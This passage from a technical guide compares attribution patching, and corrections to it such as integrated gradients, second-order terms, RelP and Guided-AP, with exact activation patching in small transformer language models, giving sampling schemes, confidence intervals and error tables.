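5. Report error, sign agreement, rank correlation and missed components for each stratum, with intervals over prompts. Give any pooled score last, and say how much weight each stratum has in it.

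In GPT-2 Small, a researcher might divide components into strata by six component types and four depth ranges: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, layers 4 to 7, and layers 8 to 11. Sampling up to 32 components from each of the 24 strata takes at most 768 exact patches per prompt pair, whereas patching every MLP neuron at just one token position would take 36,864. In small strata, such as the twelve heads in layer 0, the researcher can measure every component.

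Step 3 follows Zhang and colleagues, who sample from eight groups of equal size. They also tested taking exact measurements only of the components with the largest estimates, then using the median error of those components to adjust the estimates for the unmeasured components. This increased the average error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it for IOI in Gemma-2-9B. Errors on the largest estimates are therefore a poor guide to errors on the rest.

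Components with small estimates matter because false negatives can only be found among them. Before looking at the results, the researcher should decide how large an effect must be to count, such as a tenth of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores. A component is missed if its exact effect exceeds this threshold but its estimate is too low for it to be selected for checking.

Finding no missed components in a small sample is weak evidence that there are none. If a researcher checks 30 randomly chosen components with small estimates and finds no large effects, the 95% upper limit on the share missed is still about 10%. With 100 components, it is about 3%, or up to 90 missed neurons in a group of 3,000.

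The researcher can report error in each stratum as the summed relative error and the slope. Sign agreement should cover only components above the effect threshold. If the researcher also measures every component at the top of the list, those extra measurements should get less weight than the random ones, or the score will mostly reflect components with large estimates.

### How uncertain each score is

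Splitting components into strata leaves fewer in each, so the correlation within each stratum is much less certain. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for two observed Pearson correlations, computed with the Fisher transformation.

| Number of components | Observed correlation 0.5 | Observed correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12, such as the layers of GPT-2 Small | −0.10 to 0.83 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
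| 26, such as the layers of Gemma-2-2B | 0.14 to 0.74 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| 144, such as the heads of GPT-2 Small | 0.37 to 0.61 | 0.86 to 0.93 |

For *n* components, the method converts the correlation *r* to *z* = artanh(*r*), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converts both limits back. With *r* = 0.5 and *n* = 12, *z* is 0.549 and the margin is 0.653. The limits, −0.104 and 1.203, convert back to correlations of −0.10 and 0.83. A correlation of 0.5 over twelve layers is therefore compatible with anything from no agreement to strong agreement.

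The formula assumes independent components and roughly normally distributed effects. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a transformer, where layers depend on one another and a few effects are much larger than the rest, so even these intervals may be too narrow.

Treating every layer on every prompt as a separate data point makes this worse. Twelve layers on 100 prompts give 1,200 points, and the formula would put a correlation of 0.5 between 0.46 and 0.54. But the same twelve layers appear on every prompt, and their errors tend to recur, so the data contain much less information than 1,200 independent points would.

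Resampling prompts avoids this assumption. With 50 prompts, the researcher draws 50 at random with replacement, keeps all the components measured on each one, and recomputes every score. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of each score's results gives its interval. Prompts that share a template or differ only in a name should be drawn as a group.

Zhang and Wang use this method for many of their error figures, but they report their circuit-ranking scores without intervals. An interval computed this way shows how much a score might change with similar prompts in the same model. It doesn't show how much the score might change on other tasks or models, however many prompts the researcher uses.

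## Finding and correcting unreliable estimates

A researcher who doubts an estimate can measure the effect exactly with one forward pass, so a correction is useful only if it takes less compute than that or improves many estimates at once. Several published corrections do neither. The most useful corrections are RelP, which changes all the estimates in a single backward pass, and Guided-AP, which uses a small sample of exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates.

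### How well the reliability score finds bad estimates

Zhang and Wang tested whether the reliability score can find estimates with a relative error above 50%. They used 3,600 measurements of attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.73), so a bad estimate had a higher score than a good one in about 70% of pairs. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

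| | Error above 50% | Error below 50% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 518 | 922 | 1,440 |
| Not flagged | 64 | 2,096 | 2,160 |

Only 3% of the unflagged estimates were bad, compared with 16% overall, so a low score is quite reassuring. A high score is a reason to check the estimate, but most flagged estimates are fine.

The score also seems to work better as a yes-or-no flag than as a ranking. If we use only whether the score exceeds 0.3, the counts above give an area of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the full score. So among flagged components, higher scores must mostly go with better estimates, unless the two figures come from different sets of components.

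The results look much better when Zhang and Wang split the components into quarters by displacement length or by the size of the exact effect. In the top three quarters of either split, the area is above 0.97 in every model they tested. The poor overall result probably comes from components with tiny effects, where even a negligible absolute error can be large relative to the effect. However, they don't report how many bad estimates the top three quarters contain, and a few easy cases could produce a figure that high. Sorting by exact effect also requires measuring it first, although displacement length is available in advance.

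The share of components above the threshold varies too. In another test on Pythia-410M, only 7% were above the same threshold. That test may have covered only attention heads, which usually have good estimates, but the paper doesn't include that detail.

### A sampling test for missed components

Kramár and colleagues offer a test that puts an upper limit on how large an effect any unchecked component could have. In their example, the unchecked components are those outside the 1,024 that AtP* ranks highest.

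1. Pick a prompt pair at random, and pick a random subset of components, giving every component the same chance of inclusion.
2. Patch the whole subset in one forward pass and record the effect.
3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. For each unchecked component, take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of those that don't. If effects add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect.
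5. Use a one-sided t-test to compute an upper limit on each unchecked component's effect, and report the highest of these limits.

Suppose subsets with a head have an average effect of 0.90 and subsets without it average 0.60, so the head's estimated effect is 0.30. If the standard error is 0.05, the 95% upper limit is 0.30 + 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.38. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error and lower the limit to 0.34.

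Each run provides information about every component, so the test can bound the largest missed effect, whereas exact checks on a random sample of components show only how common missed components are. In one of Kramár and colleagues' two examples, attribution patching had missed a component with a large effect, and the bound came close to that component's true effect fairly early. In the other, it had missed no such component, and the bound kept falling as they took more samples. The test is especially efficient for large prompt sets because each run can use a different prompt pair.

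The test's main weakness is its assumption that components' effects add up. Suppose either of two heads can do a job alone, so patching one has no effect but patching both has an effect of 1. If each subset includes a head with probability 0.1, the test gives each head an effect of 0.1, although both exact effects are zero. The test also averages signed effects over prompts, so it can miss a component that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half.

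### Integrated gradients

Attribution patching uses the gradient only at the start of the path from the old activation to the new one. Integrated gradients computes it at several points along the path and averages the results:

estimate = (1/*S*) × the sum of δ · ∇*M*(*a* + *t*δ) over *S* values of *t* between 0 and 1.

Averaging the slope at several points between the two inputs gives an estimate that approaches the exact effect as points are added. For a sigmoid whose input moves from −6 to 0, using the slope at −6 gives 3% of the exact change in output, while using the average slope at −5, −3 and −1 gives 99.9%.

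If a researcher moves one component at a time, every point needs its own forward and backward pass. Approximating the component's effect with ten points takes about as much compute as 30 forward passes, whereas activation patching measures it exactly in one.

Moving all components together avoids this problem, because ten forward and ten backward passes then cover the whole model. But the result no longer estimates each component's separate effect. Suppose the output score is *xy*, and a patch moves *x* and *y* from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect, because the product stays at zero. When both move together, the gradient for each rises from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients gives each component 0.5. These add up to 1, the effect of patching both.

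This makes the joint version useful for finding circuits, where many components change at once. It is a poor substitute for patching components individually.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang correct an estimate by adding the second-order term, ½ δᵀ*H*δ. For large displacements, they divide the path into *K* equal steps, recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each step, and sum the results. The bound on the remaining error shrinks as 1/*K*². The same sigmoid example, where the exact change is 0.498, shows how this method compares with integrated gradients evaluated at the midpoint of each step.

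| Steps | Second-order correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.338 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.497 |

In real models, the benefit of a one-step correction depends on the component type. The table gives the median relative error after the correction and the typical reduction.

| Component | Error after correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 0.5–1.3% | 72–90% |
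| Residual stream | 13.6–14.2% | 66–70% |
| MLP layer output (Qwen2.5-1.5B only) | 15.7% | 68% |
| Neurons before the activation function | 11.7–15.6% | 56–67% |
| Neurons after the activation function | 4.0–6.1% | 2–7% |

The correction reduces error by the largest proportion for attention heads, although their median error was already low. Residual-stream and MLP-output errors fall by about two thirds but remain too large for a precise estimate of effect size.

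Zhang and Wang describe the 72–90% range as a reduction in top-5 error, but the figures match their table of medians. Top-5 error often falls much less.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
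| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

On IOI in Pythia-410M, where the one-step correction overshoots, five steps bring the error slightly below its uncorrected value.

The gradient approximation does not easily explain the errors in the last three rows. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, and Zhang and Wang treat it as the upper limit on accuracy. But its error in Gemma is still 40.6%, almost the same as with the five-step correction. On IOI in Pythia-410M, increasing the number of points from ten to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%.

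If two ways of following the path agree with each other but not with activation patching, the exact measurements probably differ from the estimates in some other way. They might use different token positions or different random replacement tokens. Rounding could also explain the disagreement, because Zhang and Wang kept only the gradients in 32-bit precision throughout. The high top-5 errors on factual prompts are therefore weak evidence against attribution patching itself. In Gemma, following the path removes only 11 of the 51.7 percentage points.

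### What one Hessian-vector product computes

Zhang and Wang say that two backward passes can correct every component on a prompt. They multiply *H* by the displacements of all components together, then read off each component's part of the result. For component *i*, this gives

δ*ᵢ*ᵀ*Hᵢᵢ*δ*ᵢ* + the sum of δ*ᵢ*ᵀ*Hᵢⱼ*δ*ⱼ* over all other components *j*.

The correction for patching component *i* alone needs only the first term. The cross terms describe interactions with other components that change at the same time, so they don't belong in the estimate. In the *xy* example, the first term is zero for both components, and the plain estimates of zero are already exact. The joint product would wrongly change each estimate to 0.5, the same value that joint integrated gradients gives.

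Cross terms can be much larger than a component's own term. Zhang and colleagues measured the combined size of the cross terms for attention heads on IOI in Qwen3-8B, taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The median combined size was 5.8 times a head's own term with 32 heads, and 77 times with all 1,152 heads.

A researcher can average out the cross terms by randomly flipping the sign of each displacement, computing the product, and repeating this many times. But with a ratio of 77, it would take about 77², or 6,000, products just to reduce the noise to the size of a typical head's own term. Computing a separate product for each head would take only 1,152 products and avoid this noise.

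The correction's reported accuracy probably comes from computing the products separately. One of Zhang and Wang's runs on the larger models took 28.7 GPU-hours for at most 200 prompts, or more than eight minutes per prompt. That is far too long for a single product, but plausible for about a thousand. If so, the accuracy figures are for this slow version, not the joint version that is claimed to take two backward passes.

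Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for a component rarely makes sense, because patching the component exactly takes less compute. On one task in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that a Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time. They also compared complete methods on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, and the table shows each method's summed relative error on IOI and time per layer. The selective methods treated at least 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer.

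| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One-step second-order correction | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step second-order correction | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring the whole layer exactly.

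The reliability score has a similar compute problem. Zhang and Wang recommend computing it for every component and correcting only those with high scores. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, they report that this gave 97% of the full correction's benefit with 28% of the computation. But the score contains the second-order term, so once the score is computed, correcting the estimate takes a single addition. The 28% therefore can't include the computation needed to score every head. The score is more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly.

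### RelP's replacement rules

RelP avoids this extra computation because it needs only one backward pass. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing a model's output among the inputs that contributed to it. RelP freezes the normalisation scale, halves the gradient at multiplicative gates, and replaces the slope *f*′(*z*) of an activation function *f* at input *z* with the ratio *f*(*z*)/*z*. Linear layers keep the ordinary gradient.

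Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left out another rule from the same family, one that treats attention weights as constants. This rule would have given every query and key an estimate of zero, because they affect the output only through those weights.

The activation rule is exact when a patch moves a neuron's input to zero. For other changes, it can be better or worse than the gradient, as these values for GELU show.

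| Neuron's input moves | True change in activation | Gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0 | −0.841 | −1.083 | −0.841 |
| From 1 to −2 | −0.887 | −3.250 | −2.524 |
| From −2 to 1 | +0.887 | −0.256 | +0.068 |
| From 1 to 2 | +1.113 | +1.083 | +0.841 |

In the third row, RelP gets the sign right but still misses most of the effect. It may outperform the gradient partly because it is less erratic. GELU's slope can be negative or greater than 1, while the ratio always lies between 0 and 1.

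The table shows RelP's correlations with exact effects on IOI. The change from attribution patching is in brackets.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.968 (+0.215) | 0.962 (−0.017) | 0.992 (+0.797) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.884 (+0.213) | 0.982 (+0.021) | 0.993 (+0.442) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.853 (+0.113) | 0.965 (+0.504) | 0.956 (+0.950) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.898 (+0.170) | 0.986 (+0.005) | 0.967 (+0.460) |
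| Pythia-410M | 0.874 (+0.179) | 0.903 (+0.024) | 0.948 (+0.447) |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.922 (+0.238) | 0.965 (+0.032) | 0.981 (+0.264) |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.549 (+0.319) | 0.569 (+0.174) | 0.622 (+0.151) |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.769 (+0.378) | 0.956 (+0.014) | 0.952 (+0.042) |

RelP improves estimates for MLP outputs most in the GPT-2 and Pythia models, where the ordinary estimates were worst. It has little effect on estimates for attention outputs, except in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. In GPT-2 Small, it lowers the correlation for attention outputs by 0.017, which could be noise.

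These results make RelP a good default for ranking MLP outputs and residual-stream positions, at least on IOI. But correlations don't show whether it estimates the sizes of effects accurately.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of sparse features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. On 100 held-out examples, the circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

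### Guided-AP

A few exact patches can also correct estimates for unpatched components. Zhang and colleagues introduced a method for this, Guided-AP, in October 2026. It relies on three patterns: error is concentrated in a few components, many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and each component tends to have similar errors across prompts for the same task.

On a single prompt, Guided-AP treats one MLP layer at a time and uses 256 exact patches:

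1. Rank the neurons by the size of their estimates and split them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch eight randomly chosen neurons from each group, 64 in all, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median of these errors to the estimate of every neuron that remains unpatched.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates outside the sample.

The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are −0.003, −0.002, −0.002, 0.001 and 0.050, the median is −0.002 but the mean is about 0.009, so correcting by the mean would shift most estimates in the wrong direction. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, using the median reduced the average error by 17% compared with using all 256 patches on the largest estimates, while using the mean reduced it by only 5%.

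On three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than exact checks of the largest estimates, given equal running time. The reduction was 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. Rounding in the final output scores doesn't explain the shared errors, because the reduction in Gemma was still 16% to 25% when Zhang and colleagues recomputed those scores in 64-bit precision and refitted the correction.

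The improvement is small in absolute terms. In the Gemma test above, Guided-AP reduced the error on IOI to 0.952% in 2.69 seconds per layer, compared with 1.292% for checking the largest estimates. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP is therefore worth using to estimate the sizes of many small effects, but it adds little for finding the most important neurons.

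In Gemma, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in only 43% to 51% of the prompt–layer combinations.

### Correcting averages over many prompts

When estimating a component's average effect over a large prompt set, Guided-AP measures errors on some prompts and uses them to correct the average for others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 1,600 exact patches across 50 prompts. For each head they had patched, they added its average measured error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts.

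| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | 75% less error | 79% less error |
| Subject–verb agreement | No clear change | No clear change |
| IOI | No clear improvement | 52% more error |

The factual result is impressive because exact patches covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. It fits the finding that heads' errors were most consistent on factual prompts, where they correlated at about 0.8 between two halves of the calibration set.

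The IOI failure may come from how the method chooses its measurements. It patches heads on the prompts where their estimates are largest, and the errors there may not be typical. Suppose a head has an error of 0.4 on ten such prompts and −0.1 on the other 40. Its average error is zero, so its average estimate needs no correction, but the method would add 0.4. Choosing prompts at random for each head would avoid this bias but would measure fewer large effects.

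The calibration also needs many prompts to be worthwhile. With the same total compute, checking the largest estimates on each prompt gave better averages than calibrating in every comparison at 100 prompts and in ten of twelve at 1,000. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it breaks even after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

### Spending a small budget by stratum

Suppose a researcher has enough compute for 400 exact patches on the John and Mary prompts in GPT-2 Small. The researcher patches each head or MLP layer at all token positions together, and studies neurons only at the final position, after their activation function. The researcher can then patch every component in the strata that have few components, so only the neuron estimates remain uncertain.

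| Stratum | Components | Exact patches |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, at the five positions that can matter | 60 | 60 |
| MLP layer outputs | 12 | 12 |
| Attention-head outputs | 144 | 144 |
| Neurons, random sample | 36,864 in total | 64 |
| Neurons with the largest estimates | | 120 |

The first 216 patches replace every estimate for the residual stream, MLP outputs and heads, so these strata need no correction. The random sample takes 16 neurons from each of the four depth ranges. Suppose it gives these results:

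| Layers | Negative errors out of 16 | Median error | Change to unpatched estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −0.0001 | None |
| 1–3 | 7 | 0.0001 | None |
| 4–7 | 13 | −0.0002 | Subtract 0.0002 |
| 8–11 | 14 | −0.0004 | Subtract 0.0004 |

The correction would then lower the estimate for an unpatched neuron in layer 9 from 0.0030 to 0.0026. In this example, the researcher corrects a stratum only if at least 12 of the 16 errors share a sign. If positive and negative errors were equally likely, this would happen about 8% of the time.

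Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each layer, so a correction pooled across several layers needs to be checked. The researcher can compute the median from eight of the sampled neurons and test whether correcting with it reduces the error on the other eight. If it doesn't, the estimates should be left uncorrected.

Queries and keys would need separate patches, run after the query-key fix has removed the most predictable errors. A larger model may also have more heads than the available patches can cover. Gemma-2-9B has 672, so 400 patches would allow exact checks of only a random sample of heads and those with the largest estimates, as for the neurons here.
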